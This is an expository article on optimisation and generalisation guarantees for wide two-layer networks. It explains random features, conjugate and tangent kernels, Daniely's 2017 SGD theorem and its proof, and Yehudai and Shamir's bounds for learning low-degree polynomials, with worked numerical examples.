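# Guarantees for training wide two-layer networks by comparison with random features

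## Two-layer networks, random features and kernels

A two-layer neural network computes many simple nonlinear responses to an input and adds them up with adjustable weights. The units that compute these responses are called neurons, and with enough of them the network can approximate any continuous function. Practitioners train networks by gradient descent, starting from random weights and repeatedly shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on a set of examples. The general theory of optimisation allows this procedure to get stuck at a poor setting of the weights, yet large networks routinely reach zero training error. They do so even when random labels replace the true ones, an experimental finding that motivated *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018).

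From 2017 on, a family of theorems offered an explanation for overparameterised networks, which have more neurons or weights than they need to fit the data. If a two-layer network is wide enough, training barely changes its hidden neurons. The network then behaves like an older, simpler method that draws nonlinear features of the input at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only how to weight them. The guarantees for that method therefore also apply to the network. A large part of the dispute in later work is about whether the method's weaknesses do too.

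### The network and its training

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and has m hidden neurons. The number m is its width. Neuron r has a vector wᵣ of d hidden weights and a single output weight aᵣ, and the network's output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x),

where the sum runs over all m neurons, wᵣ·x is the inner product, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Most of the theorems use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is "on" for an input when wᵣ·x ≥ 0 and otherwise outputs zero. The record of which neurons are on for which training inputs is the activation pattern. Du and colleagues start from a typical random initialisation: every hidden weight comes from a standard normal distribution, and every output weight is +1 or −1 with equal chance.

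The training data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a loss function scores each prediction f(xᵢ). When y is a number, the usual choice is the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)². When y is a class label, +1 or −1, common choices are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). The hinge loss is zero when the prediction has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The logistic loss is smooth and keeps falling as y f(x) grows, but never reaches zero. The training loss L is the sum or average of these losses over the n examples.

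Gradient descent replaces the weights θ by θ − η∇L(θ) at each step, where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient on one randomly chosen example or a small batch, so each step takes less computation but is noisier. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps and follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Proofs often treat this idealization first because the algebra is simpler.

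The difficulty is that L is not convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and every local minimum of such a function is a global one. All three losses are convex in the prediction f(x), but not in the hidden weights. For example, with one neuron, a = 1, a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1, and the squared loss, the training loss is ½(max(0, w) − 1)². This loss is ½ at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1, but halfway between, at w = 0, it is ½, which is above the average of ¼. Gradient descent started at w = −1 never moves, because the neuron outputs 0 for every negative w and the slope there is zero.

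If the hidden weights are frozen and only the output weights are trained, the prediction is linear in the trained weights, so a loss that is convex in the prediction is also convex in those weights. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, start from the fact that the loss is convex in the output weights but not in the hidden ones. Du and colleagues caution that training only the output layer and training only the hidden layer can both reach zero training error in a wide network, but they produce different functions.

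### Random features

The idea of training only the last layer of a randomly wired network goes back to Rosenblatt's perceptron machine of the 1950s, but its modern theory came from the study of kernels. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their features, K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), where the feature vector Φ may have infinitely many entries. Kernel methods fit linear predictors on Φ without computing Φ explicitly, because they need only the kernel values between pairs of training inputs. But n examples form n² pairs, which makes training slow on large datasets. In 2007, training on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation.

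In that year Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed to replace Φ by a short random list of features and to fit an ordinary linear predictor on it. For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the recipe is to draw m vectors ω₁, …, ωₘ from a standard normal distribution and to use the features cos(ωᵣ·x)/√m and sin(ωᵣ·x)/√m. The inner product of two such feature vectors is

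(1/m) Σᵣ cos(ωᵣ·(x − x′)),

an average of m independent terms, each of which has the kernel value as its expectation. For a given pair of inputs, the chance that the average misses the kernel by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−mε²/2). With 1,000 draws, an error of 0.1 or more has a probability below 1.4%.

How well this works depends on the features. On a forest-cover classification task with 522,000 examples, the cosine features misclassified 11.6% of test points, compared with 2.2% for an exact kernel machine. Random grid features matched the 2.2% and took 25 minutes, compared with 44 hours for the exact method.

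The sequel of 2008, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, no longer starts from a kernel. Its procedure draws parameters w₁, …, wₘ from any chosen distribution p, passes the input through bounded nonlinear functions φ(x; wᵣ), and fits the output weights by convex optimisation. If φ is a neuron, this is a two-layer network with a frozen hidden layer. The guarantee concerns target functions of the form

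f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C p(w) for every w.

The condition means that the target cannot put large weight on neurons that the random draw rarely produces. For a loss with bounded slope, such as the hinge loss, the fitted predictor's expected loss on new data exceeds the best in this class by at most order C(1/√n + 1/√m), apart from a logarithmic factor in the failure probability. The 1/√m term comes from giving each drawn neuron wᵣ the output weight α(wᵣ)/(m p(wᵣ)). The network is then an average of m independent random functions with expectation f, and such averages converge to their expectation at the rate 1/√m.

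The bound depends on the difficulty of the target only through the constant C. If the target depends on neurons in a direction that p almost never draws, C is very large, and the bound gives no useful guarantee until m is of order C². The method is still attractive for targets it can approximate well. In the paper's experiments, it needed more nonlinear units than Adaboost, which selects each unit by optimisation, to reach a similar accuracy, but it finished ten to a thousand times sooner.

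### Kernel norm and Gram matrix

The averaging argument also works in the other direction, from neurons to a kernel. Let the features be the vector of hidden outputs σ(wᵣ·x)/√m. Their inner product for two inputs, K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σᵣ σ(wᵣ·x) σ(wᵣ·x′), approaches the expectation of σ(w·x) σ(w·x′) over a single random neuron as m grows. That expectation is a kernel. Fang and colleagues show why the limit makes sense even though the number of output weights goes to infinity with m. If training penalises the squared size of the output weights, the best output weights are a linear combination of the n training feature vectors. The predictor can therefore be written as Σᵢ βᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with n coefficients whatever the width.

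The kernel norm of a function f measures how hard f is to represent with a given kernel. It is the size ‖v‖ of the smallest vector v for which f(x) = v·Φ(x) holds for every input x. *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) cites the standard result that, for a kernel scaled so that K(x, x) = 1 and a loss of slope at most 1, about (M/ε)² examples are enough for stochastic gradient descent to get within ε of the best function of kernel norm M.

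On a finite training set, all the relevant information about the kernel is in the Gram matrix, the n by n table of values K(xᵢ, xⱼ). A small case shows how the two notions fit together. Let the inputs be the three numbers −1, 0 and 1, and let the features be Φ(x) = (1, x, x²), so that K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ + x²x′². The Gram matrix is:

| | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
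| **1** | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The function f(x) = x fits the labels −1, 0, 1 with v = (0, 1, 0), so its norm is 1. Fitting the alternating labels 1, −1, 1 requires f(x) = 2x² − 1, which has v = (−1, 0, 2) and norm √5, about 2.2. In general, if the Gram matrix K is invertible and y is the vector of labels, the function of smallest norm that fits the labels has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y.

If the middle input moves from 0 to 0.9, close to its neighbour at 1, and the labels still alternate, the required norm rises from 2.2 to about 14. Two nearly identical inputs now have opposite labels, so fitting them requires large coefficients. The least eigenvalue of the Gram matrix also falls, from 0.44 to about 0.01. Since yᵀK⁻¹y is at most ‖y‖² divided by the least eigenvalue, a lower bound on that eigenvalue gives an upper bound on the norm needed to fit any labelling of these inputs. The least eigenvalue, written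 λ0 when the kernel is that of an infinitely wide network, also bounds how slowly training error can fall.

### Two feature families from one network

A two-layer network contains two sets of random features, and which set matters depends on which weights one trains. Write aᵣ⁰ and wᵣ⁰ for the initial weights and f₀ for the initial network. If the weights move only a little, the first-order approximation is

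f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σᵣ (aᵣ − aᵣ⁰) σ(wᵣ⁰·x) + (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ⁰ (wᵣ − wᵣ⁰)·x 1[wᵣ⁰·x ≥ 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The first sum is a linear predictor on the neuron features, σ(wᵣ⁰·x), which are the hidden outputs at initialisation. There are m of them. The second sum is a linear predictor on the gradient features, x·1[wᵣ⁰·x ≥ 0], the input itself switched on or off by each neuron. Each of these is a vector of length d, so they supply md numbers.

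For the ReLU, σ(w·x) equals (w·x)·1[w·x ≥ 0]. As long as no neuron switches on or off for a given input, the network's output on that input is exactly linear in the hidden weights, however far they have moved, so all the nonlinearity comes from neurons that switch. This is why much of the work in proofs about ReLU networks goes into counting changes in the activation pattern.

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, sort the early theorems by which weights are trained. Some papers train every layer and compare the result with neuron features. Others train only the hidden weights and compare the result with gradient features. Fixing the output weights reduces a ReLU network's expressive power only a little, because σ(cz) = cσ(z) for any c ≥ 0, so a hidden weight vector can absorb the size of its output weight. Fixing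 them may still change how fast the network trains and how well it generalises.

Each family has its infinite-width kernel. For the neuron features it is the conjugate kernel,

K(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x) σ(w·x′)],

with the expectation over a standard normal vector w. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, defined it for a broad range of architectures under the name "dual kernel"; "conjugate" is Daniely's later term. For the ReLU and inputs of length 1 it depends only on ρ = x·x′:

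K(x, x′) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / (2π).

This gives ½ for identical inputs, about 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. Daniely and colleagues multiply the ReLU by √2, which doubles these values. They also bounded the width at which a finite network approximates the kernel. For two layers and a fixed pair of inputs, a width of order log(1/δ)/ε² brings the finite average within ε of its limit with probability 1 − δ. Their proof requires a larger width, growing like R⁴/ε⁴, to come within ε, in loss, of every function of kernel norm at most R by adjusting only the output weights. They considered that growth "rather large" and left open whether it could be improved.

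The kernel for gradient features is a case of the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined for networks of any depth as

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ), summed over all trained weights θ.

The definition falls out of the chain rule. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, every weight moves in proportion to its own derivative, and the prediction at any input x changes at the rate

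df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

Each training example pulls the prediction at x towards correcting its own error, and the kernel sets the strength of the pull. When only the hidden weights of a ReLU network move, and the output weights are ±1, the infinite-width tangent kernel at initialisation is

Θ(x, x′) = x·x′ P(w·x ≥ 0 and w·x′ ≥ 0),

where P is the probability over a random neuron w; for inputs of length 1 this comes to ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π). When the output weights move as well, the conjugate kernel is added to it.

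In general, Θ changes during training because the derivatives depend on the current weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, Θ converges to a fixed kernel at initialisation and stays constant during any bounded period of training. Their proof that it stays constant assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU because of its kink at zero, although they doubted that the assumption was necessary. More important for the theorems on finite networks, the result covers only the infinite-width limit, so it does not specify how many neurons are enough for a given data set.

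### Output scale and paired initialisation

The factor 1/√m in front of the network determines how far the weights have to move. At initialisation the m terms of the sum have random signs, so they largely cancel and the sum is of order √m. Dividing by √m leaves an output of order 1 at any width. During training, the changes to the terms can add up instead of cancelling. For an input x of length 1, about half the neurons are on. If each of these shifts its weights by a distance s in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about (m/2)·s/√m = s√m/2, so a shift of 2/√m per neuron raises it by 1. For m = 10,000 this shift is 0.02. Since w·x is a standard normal variable at initialisation, only about 1.6% of neurons start close enough to zero for such a shift to turn them on or off. Fitting many examples at once takes more movement, so the required width depends on the data. With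 a smaller output scale, the weights would have to move further, and the comparison with fixed features could fail.

The initial output f₀ is random noise of order 1, about as large as the labels, and training must first undo it. Paired initialisation removes this noise by drawing m/2 neurons, copying each of them, and giving the two neurons in each pair opposite output weights. Their contributions cancel for every input, so the network's output starts at exactly zero. Their gradients also have opposite signs, so training moves the two neurons in opposite directions and their effects on the output add up. The average that defines the kernel keeps the same limit, though it now uses only m/2 independent draws.

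Daniely gets a zero start more simply, by setting all output weights to zero. Every aᵣ⁰ in the first-order approximation is then zero, so the gradient features drop out, but this does not affect a proof that relies on neuron features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a zero start combined with a large output scale makes almost any smooth model follow its linear approximation, which they called lazy training.

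### The reduction that the theorems share

Suppose that some linear predictor on the initial features has a low loss and a moderate norm. If the features were frozen, training would be a convex problem, and gradient descent would reach a loss nearly as low within a number of steps that depends on the norm and the desired accuracy. In the real network the features move, but widening the network reduces how far each neuron moves without increasing the number of steps. Past a certain width, the features stay so close to their initial values that the guarantee for the frozen problem still holds with a small extra error. The network therefore learns at least what a linear predictor on its initial features learns, and it may do better than the proof shows. For each kind of target, one must separately prove that a suitable predictor of moderate norm exists. Yehudai and Shamir concluded that the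 argument can only explain the learning of functions that random features could already learn.

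## Daniely's 2017 theorem: training every layer

Before his 2017 theorem, Daniely knew of one earlier proof that stochastic gradient descent can successfully train a whole network from a random start in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the width and the number of steps grow no faster than fixed powers of the quantities that describe the problem. Other positive results of the period applied to algorithms very different from gradient descent, or to training only the last layer.

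### The earlier guarantee for polynomials

The exception was a theorem by Andoni, Panigrahy and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Polynomials with Neural Networks*. It concerns a two-layer network with exponential activation, trained with squared error to learn a polynomial of degree k in d variables. The inputs follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution. The hidden weights start as random complex numbers and the output weights start at zero. Gradient descent on both layers then comes within ε of the polynomial if the width is of order d^(6k)/ε³.

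Andoni and colleagues first treat the easier case, a frozen hidden layer, where a width of order d^(2k)/ε² is enough. For ten variables and degree 2, the power of d alone gives 10,000 neurons with the hidden layer frozen and 10¹² with both layers trained. The proof for the frozen case is short and starts from the current error, written as a linear combination of the m hidden outputs, with coefficient vector c, plus a remainder of size at most ε. At the start, ‖c‖² is of order d^(2k)/m. As long as the combination has size ε or more, each step of size η lowers ‖c‖² by at least ηε². Since ‖c‖² cannot fall below zero, this can last at most about d^(2k)/(ηε²m) steps. With η proportional to 1/m, the number of steps does not depend on the width.

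When the hidden weights are trained too, each step still changes all m output weights at once, so the network's output approaches the target at a speed proportional to m, while each neuron's hidden weights change at a speed that doesn't grow with m. In a wide enough network, the output layer therefore finishes training before the hidden weights have changed enough to affect the result.

Daniely kept this idea and removed most of the 2014 theorem's restrictions. That theorem covers only depth-two networks with Gaussian or uniform inputs and polynomial targets of constant degree. It also concerns full gradient descent, with enough samples at each step to estimate the gradient accurately, whereas practitioners use small batches.

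### The statement for two layers

The network can be written as f(x) = Σᵣ uᵣ σ(wᵣ·x), where the output weight uᵣ = aᵣ/√m includes the scaling factor 1/√m. The inputs have length 1, and the examples can come from any distribution D. The loss must be convex in the prediction, with slope at most 1. The hinge and logistic losses qualify, but the squared loss does not, because its slope is unbounded.

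The theorem compares the trained network with the best function of norm at most M for the conjugate kernel. For a ReLU network with one output, Daniely's conditions come to the following, apart from constant factors:

- The step size is at most ε/m.
- The number of steps is at least M²/ε² at that largest step size, and proportionally more at a smaller one.
- The width is at least M⁶ log(1/(εδ))/ε⁴ + d.
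- All output weights start at zero, and the hidden weights start as standard normal draws.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the network's expected loss at some step is within ε of that of the best function in the class. This holds for any batch size, including a single example per step.

With one example per step, M²/ε² steps use M²/ε² examples. Learning with the kernel directly takes the same number, and no algorithm with the same guarantee can use fewer, up to a constant factor. Training the hidden layer therefore requires no extra data, but the network's width has to grow with the sixth power of M.

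Each step draws fresh examples from D, so the bound applies directly to new data. If training instead draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the same bound applies to the training loss. The guarantee covers only a limited period of training. At a fixed step size, the required width grows with the square of the number of steps, because the hidden weights can move further in a longer run.

Since D is arbitrary, the theorem guarantees a low loss only if some function of moderate norm has one. Polynomials of constant degree with moderate coefficients, for example, have moderate norm. If the neurons also have bias terms, the theorem implies that stochastic gradient descent can learn any continuous function on the sphere, although the width and the number of steps may be enormous. Classical approximation theorems had shown only that suitable weights exist. In support, Daniely cited experiments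 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, in which functions in the conjugate kernel class of ordinary convolutional networks performed nearly as well as the trained networks.

The full theorem also covers deeper networks, including convolutional ones. Each additional fully connected ReLU layer multiplies the width in the bound by 8⁴, or 4,096, so the bound stays polynomial as long as the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the input dimension. Daniely believed this was the first polynomial-time guarantee for the standard training algorithm on networks with more than two layers.

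### The core of the proof

Yehudai and Shamir state the optimisation argument separately, without kernels. Their statement assumes the hinge loss, inputs of length at most 1 and labels ±1. The activation σ has slope at most L, and σ(0) is at most L. The initial hidden weight matrix W₀ has norm at most √m, and the initial output weight vector has length at most 1/√m. Standard normal hidden weights satisfy the norm condition up to a constant factor once m is at least of order d, which is why Daniely's width includes the term d.

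Now take any fixed vector u* of output weights with length at most C/√m, where C ≥ 1. Let L_D(W, u) be the expected loss of the network with hidden weights W and output weights u. Suppose that

m ≥ 64C⁶L²/ε⁴,

and run stochastic gradient descent on all weights for T = 4C²/ε² steps of size ε/(8m). Then at some step t the expected value of L_D(Wₜ, uₜ) is at most L_D(W₀, u*) + ε.

The vector u*, called the comparator, appears only in the proof, and the training algorithm never computes it. Under the theorem, training every layer does at least about as well as freezing the hidden layer at its initial weights and choosing good output weights for it. For a ReLU network with C = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 40,000 steps and 640 billion neurons.

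The proof has three parts. To keep the constants simple, we use the ReLU, for which L = 1, and start the output weights at exactly zero. Let hₜ(x) be the vector of the m hidden outputs at step t, so that the prediction is uₜ·hₜ(x).

### Good output weights exist at initialisation

Let f* be a function of kernel norm at most M. The aim is to find output weights u* that, applied to the initial hidden layer, do nearly as well as f*. In an earlier version of this result, by Daniely and colleagues, the width for ReLU networks grew with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. Daniely removed that dependence.

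Representing f* may take infinitely many features, so the proof first replaces it by something simpler. Imagine running stochastic gradient descent in the kernel's own feature space with steps of size ε. Within M²/ε² steps it reaches a loss within ε of that of f*, and each step adds a small multiple of the feature vector of one example. Some function of the form

Σᵢ βᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with at most M²/ε² terms and every |βᵢ| ≤ ε,

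is therefore nearly as good as f*, and its norm is no larger.

Next, replace the kernel K(x, x′) by its average over the neurons actually drawn, h₀(x)·h₀(x′)/m. The function becomes u*·h₀(x), with

u* = (1/m) Σᵢ βᵢ h₀(xᵢ).

This is a network with the initial hidden weights, as required. If every kernel value in the sum is accurate to within ε²/M², the prediction changes by at most (M²/ε²) · ε · (ε²/M²) = ε, and so does the loss. An average of m independent terms reaches this accuracy when m is of order M⁴/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor. The approximation may still fail on a fraction of inputs of order ε/M, but the prediction errors there are at most of order M, so these inputs add at most order ε to the expected loss.

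By the same formula, ‖u*‖² is 1/m times a double sum of βᵢβⱼ multiplied by approximate kernel values. With exact kernel values, the double sum would be the squared kernel norm, which is at most M². Allowing for the approximation error gives ‖u*‖ ≤ 2M/√m, so we can set C = 2M. The width 64C⁶/ε⁴ then has the same powers of M and 1/ε as Daniely's theorem, the sixth and fourth respectively.

### The hidden weights move too little to spoil them

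The comparator u* was chosen for the hidden outputs h₀(x), but at step t the network's hidden outputs are hₜ(x). The gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden weights has length at most ‖uₜ‖, because each neuron's part of the gradient is proportional to its output weight and the input has length at most 1. One step therefore moves the hidden weights by at most η‖uₜ‖.

From a very loose bound on ‖uₜ‖, Yehudai and Shamir conclude that hₜ(x) differs from h₀(x) by at most 2tε in length. If the comparator is used with the current hidden layer, its prediction has then changed by at most

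(C/√m) · 2tε ≤ 8C³/(ε√m),

where the right-hand side puts in the full number of steps, t = 4C²/ε². This is at most ε exactly when m ≥ 64C⁶/ε⁴. The whole width condition comes from this one inequality.

For two layers, the condition is far stricter than necessary. Output weights that start at zero grow by at most 2η√m per step, since the hidden outputs have length at most about 2√m. After all the steps, their length is at most C²/(ε√m). Multiplying this by the total step length, Tη = C²/(2εm), shows that the hidden weights move by at most C⁴/(2ε²m^(3/2)). The comparator's prediction therefore changes by at most C⁵/(2ε²m²). In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 7,100 neurons bring this change below ε, compared with the 640 billion in the theorem. The width needed for a good u* to exist, of order M⁴/ε⁴, is then the larger requirement.

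### The regret bound

The proof must still show that the output weights find a solution as good as u* while the features beneath them keep changing. Online convex optimisation applies here because it studies gradient steps on a sequence of convex functions g₁, …, g_T that may differ from step to step. The regret is how much worse these steps do in total than one fixed point u*.

Here gₜ(u) is the loss on the example drawn at step t, with output weights u and the current hidden weights Wₜ. It is convex in u. When stochastic gradient descent updates all the weights, the output weights make an ordinary gradient step on gₜ. Expanding the squared distance to u* gives

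‖uₜ₊₁ − u*‖² = ‖uₜ − u*‖² − 2η ∇gₜ(uₜ)·(uₜ − u*) + η²‖∇gₜ(uₜ)‖².

By convexity, ∇gₜ(uₜ)·(uₜ − u*) is at least gₜ(uₜ) − gₜ(u*). Every step on which the network does worse than the comparator therefore brings its output weights closer to u*, except for the last term, which is small when η is small. Summing over all steps cancels the intermediate distances. If no gradient is longer than G, this leaves

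Σₜ gₜ(uₜ) ≤ Σₜ gₜ(u*) + ‖u* − u₀‖²/(2η) + ηTG²/2.

This derivation does not require the functions gₜ to be similar. The hidden layer can change at every step as long as u* stays good for all the resulting functions, which the previous part of the proof ensures.

After dividing by T, the starting-distance term is at most ε, because the starting distance is at most C/√m. The last term is at most ε/4, because the gradient length G is at most 2√m. The movement of the hidden layer adds at most ε to the comparator's loss. Because each example is fresh, taking expectations turns the losses on single examples into expected losses on D. The network's expected loss, averaged over the run, therefore exceeds L_D(W₀, u*) by at most 2.25ε, and at least one step has an expected loss no higher than that average. Yehudai and Shamir, who also allow small nonzero output weights at the start, get a bound of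 4ε. Starting with a smaller ε removes either factor and changes only the constants.

### Starting from a random output layer

Practitioners usually initialize the output layer at random as well. In this scaling, each output weight then has variance 1/m, so the vector u₀ has length about 1, far longer than the comparator's M/√m. The regret bound contains the squared distance from u₀ to u*. After Daniely's M²/ε² steps of size ε/m, that term adds about εm/(2M²) to the average loss, which grows with the width m. Training for longer would shrink this term but would also let the hidden weights move further.

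Daniely's separate theorem for training every layer is weaker in several respects. It covers only classification with the logistic loss, and it requires that some function of kernel norm M separate all the data with a margin of 1. The activation must be bounded, with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. The number of steps rises from order M²/ε² to order M⁴/ε⁴, although the width still depends on the same powers of M and ε.

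The proof tracks the loss rather than the distance to u*. On a misclassified example, the network assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so moving the output weights in the direction of u* lowers the loss on that example at no less than a fixed rate. The same movement never raises the loss on a correctly classified example, because u* separates that example too. So while the error rate is well above ε, the gradient has norm at least of order ε√m/M, and each step lowers the expected loss by at least a fixed amount. The loss starts at a moderate value and cannot become negative, so the error rate eventually falls to order ε. If the data were not separable, the gradients from examples that u* fails to separate could cancel those from the other examples.

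This argument bounds the initial loss and the final error only on average, and the theorem guarantees success only with probability at least 1/4, over both the initial weights and the examples. One can improve the chance of success by repeating the training with new random weights and new examples and testing each result on further data. The chance that ten independent runs all fail is at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The restriction to separable data is harder to overcome, because real labels often contain errors.

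### The capacity gap

To measure how much of what a network can learn is covered by his theorem, Daniely defined the capacity of a class of learning problems as the number of examples the best algorithm needs to reach a 10% error rate, with probability at least 90%, on every problem in the class. For a class of functions, this capacity is within a constant factor of the VC dimension, the standard measure of complexity in learning theory.

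Daniely compares the capacities of two classes of functions for a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons and about m inputs, which has about m² weights. The class of all functions the network can compute has a capacity of order m², while the class his theorem guarantees it can learn has a capacity of order m^(1/3). The exponent 1/3 follows from the width condition, because at a fixed accuracy, functions of norm M take about M² examples to learn and the theorem requires about M⁶ neurons. For a million neurons, ignoring constants, the capacities are 10¹² and 100.

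Part of this gap comes from loose estimates in the proof. A tighter estimate of how far the hidden weights move in a two-layer network shows that about M⁴ neurons are enough, which raises the guaranteed capacity to order m^(1/2), or 1,000 for a million neurons. But Daniely did not expect anyone to close the gap completely. Results on computational hardness suggest that no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a network of moderate size can compute. With a few exceptions, every class known to be efficiently learnable is contained in a class of linear predictors on fixed features or of linear functions over a finite field. He therefore thought it natural to analyse gradient descent through linear classes, and believed that this approach could give much better bounds.

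Daniely challenged his readers to prove that stochastic gradient descent on this architecture, with the ReLU or any other activation, learns some class whose capacity grows faster than m. Neuron features alone are not enough, because a linear predictor on m fixed features has a capacity of order m at most. Gradient features provide md numbers instead of m. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (Daniely, 2019) uses them to prove guarantees with a nearly optimal number of parameters for inputs that are well spread over the sphere.

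## Learning low-degree polynomials

Daniely's theorem compares the trained network with every function of moderate kernel norm, but a function's kernel norm is hard to determine from its formula. Polynomials are a more concrete class for comparison. A polynomial, such as 3x₁x₂ − x₄², is a weighted sum of monomials, and its degree is the largest number of factors in any monomial, here 2. Daniely showed that wide networks learn polynomials of constant degree, but did not work out how wide they must be. Yehudai and Shamir give a self-contained proof with an explicit width.

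### The theorem and its conditions

The setting is the same as in the paper's competition result, with the hinge loss and with L bounding the activation's slope. The activation must also have a Taylor series σ(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + …, and each hidden weight starts at a uniformly random value between −1/√d and 1/√d.

Take any polynomial P of degree at most k whose coefficients have size at most α, where α ≥ 1. Suppose that the first k Taylor coefficients of the activation lie between a and A, and set

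β = αᵏ (A/a)ᵏ (12d)^(2k²).

Stochastic gradient descent trains all the weights for 4β²/ε² steps of size ε/(8m). If the width is at least 64β⁶L² log(1/δ)/ε⁴, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, the network's expected loss at some step is within ε of P's.

The Taylor coefficients also restrict P, which can contain a monomial of degree j only if aⱼ is nonzero. For example, the series of the hyperbolic tangent has only odd powers. A network with this activation and no bias terms satisfies f(−x) = −f(x) for any weights, so it cannot represent x₁². A small nonzero coefficient is acceptable, but it increases the ratio A/a and hence the width.

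The competition result reduces the problem to finding output weights of length at most C/√m, for some constant C, with which the hidden layer, frozen at initialization, approximately computes P.

### From an integral over neurons to a finite sample

Suppose first that P is an average over all possible neurons,

P(x) = E[g(w) σ(w·x)], with |g(w)| ≤ C for every w,

where w has the distribution of the initial hidden weights. Rahimi and Recht's guarantee of 2008 concerns the same kind of function, with g(w) in place of their ratio α(w)/p(w). As there, drawing m neurons and giving neuron r the output weight g(wᵣ)/m approximates P, here with an error of order LC/√m at any single input. The vector of output weights has length at most C/√m, as the competition result requires.

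The proof needs the same accuracy for all inputs at once, so it studies the largest error over all x. Replacing one neuron changes this largest error by at most order LC/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function that depends only slightly on each of many independent draws, then keeps the largest error close to its expectation. A separate argument bounds that expectation by 4LC/√m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is therefore at most

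(LC/√m)(4 + √(2 log(1/δ)))

for every input. With L = C = 1 and δ = 0.01, 10,000 neurons bring it down to about 0.07. The dimension d affects the error only through C, so the size of g decides how many neurons the network needs.

### Writing a polynomial as an integral

To find g, we expand the activation as a sum of terms aᵢ(w·x)ⁱ. Each power (w·x)ⁱ is a sum of monomials in x, each multiplied by the same monomial in w. Averaging against g produces a polynomial in x whose coefficients depend on the averages of g(w) times monomials in w. We need to choose g so that these averages give the coefficients of the target polynomial.

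Yehudai and Shamir build g from Legendre polynomials, which begin 1, w, (3w² − 1)/2. These are orthogonal on the interval from −1 to 1, meaning the product of any two different ones has average zero there. Multiplying one Legendre polynomial per coordinate gives an orthogonal family in d variables. Each monomial in w is a linear combination of members of this family whose degree in each coordinate is no higher than the monomial's, so one can solve for the coefficients of g one after another, starting with the constant.

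For P(x) = x₁x₂, the right choice is g(w) = c·d·w₁w₂ for some constant c. Each wᵢ² has average 1/(3d), so the quadratic Taylor term contributes 2a₂c x₁x₂/(9d), which equals x₁x₂ if c = 9d/(2a₂). The softplus activation log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU, has a₂ = 1/8, so c = 360 when d = 10. The constant is large because |w·x| is typically below 0.2. The activation is almost linear over this range, so producing x₁x₂ from its slight curvature takes large output weights.

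Yehudai and Shamir state that the construction gives P exactly, but their proof drops the Taylor terms above degree k, which generally leave a remainder. In the example, the remainder is at most about 0.8% of x₁x₂. Sometimes no bounded g can remove it. For example, with the exponential activation in one dimension, an exact formula for the polynomial x would also have to hold at imaginary inputs x = it. There the magnitude of the average never exceeds the maximum of |g|, while |x| grows without limit. The proof therefore does not fully establish the formula for β. For inputs of length 1, Daniely's theorem still implies the broader conclusion that a width polynomial in d is enough for each fixed degree.

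### The width in numbers

For d = 10, k = 2 and α = A/a = 1, β is 120⁸, about 4 × 10¹⁶, and β⁶ is 120⁴⁸, about 10¹⁰⁰. With ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the other factors raise the width above 10¹⁰⁵. Training takes about 7 × 10³⁵ steps, each with a fresh example. A polynomial of degree 2 in ten variables has only 66 coefficients, which a linear predictor on the 66 monomials could learn directly.

For a fixed degree k, the bound grows like d^(12k²), which is polynomial in d. The exponent is 12 for degree 1, 48 for degree 2 and 108 for degree 3. At degree 2, doubling the number of variables multiplies the width bound by 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. A polynomial bound rules out exponential growth in d, which matters for whether a class of functions is learnable in principle, but its exponent can be arbitrarily large.

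Some growth with the degree is unavoidable for fixed features, but much of this bound comes from rounding. In the recursion, the bound on the coefficients of g grows by a factor of (12d)ʲ at degree j, and these factors multiply to 120³ for degree 2. The proof rounds this up to 120⁴, multiplies by a bound of 11² on the number of terms, and rounds up again to 120⁸. Without the rounding, β would be about 2 × 10⁸ and β⁶ about 10⁵⁰.

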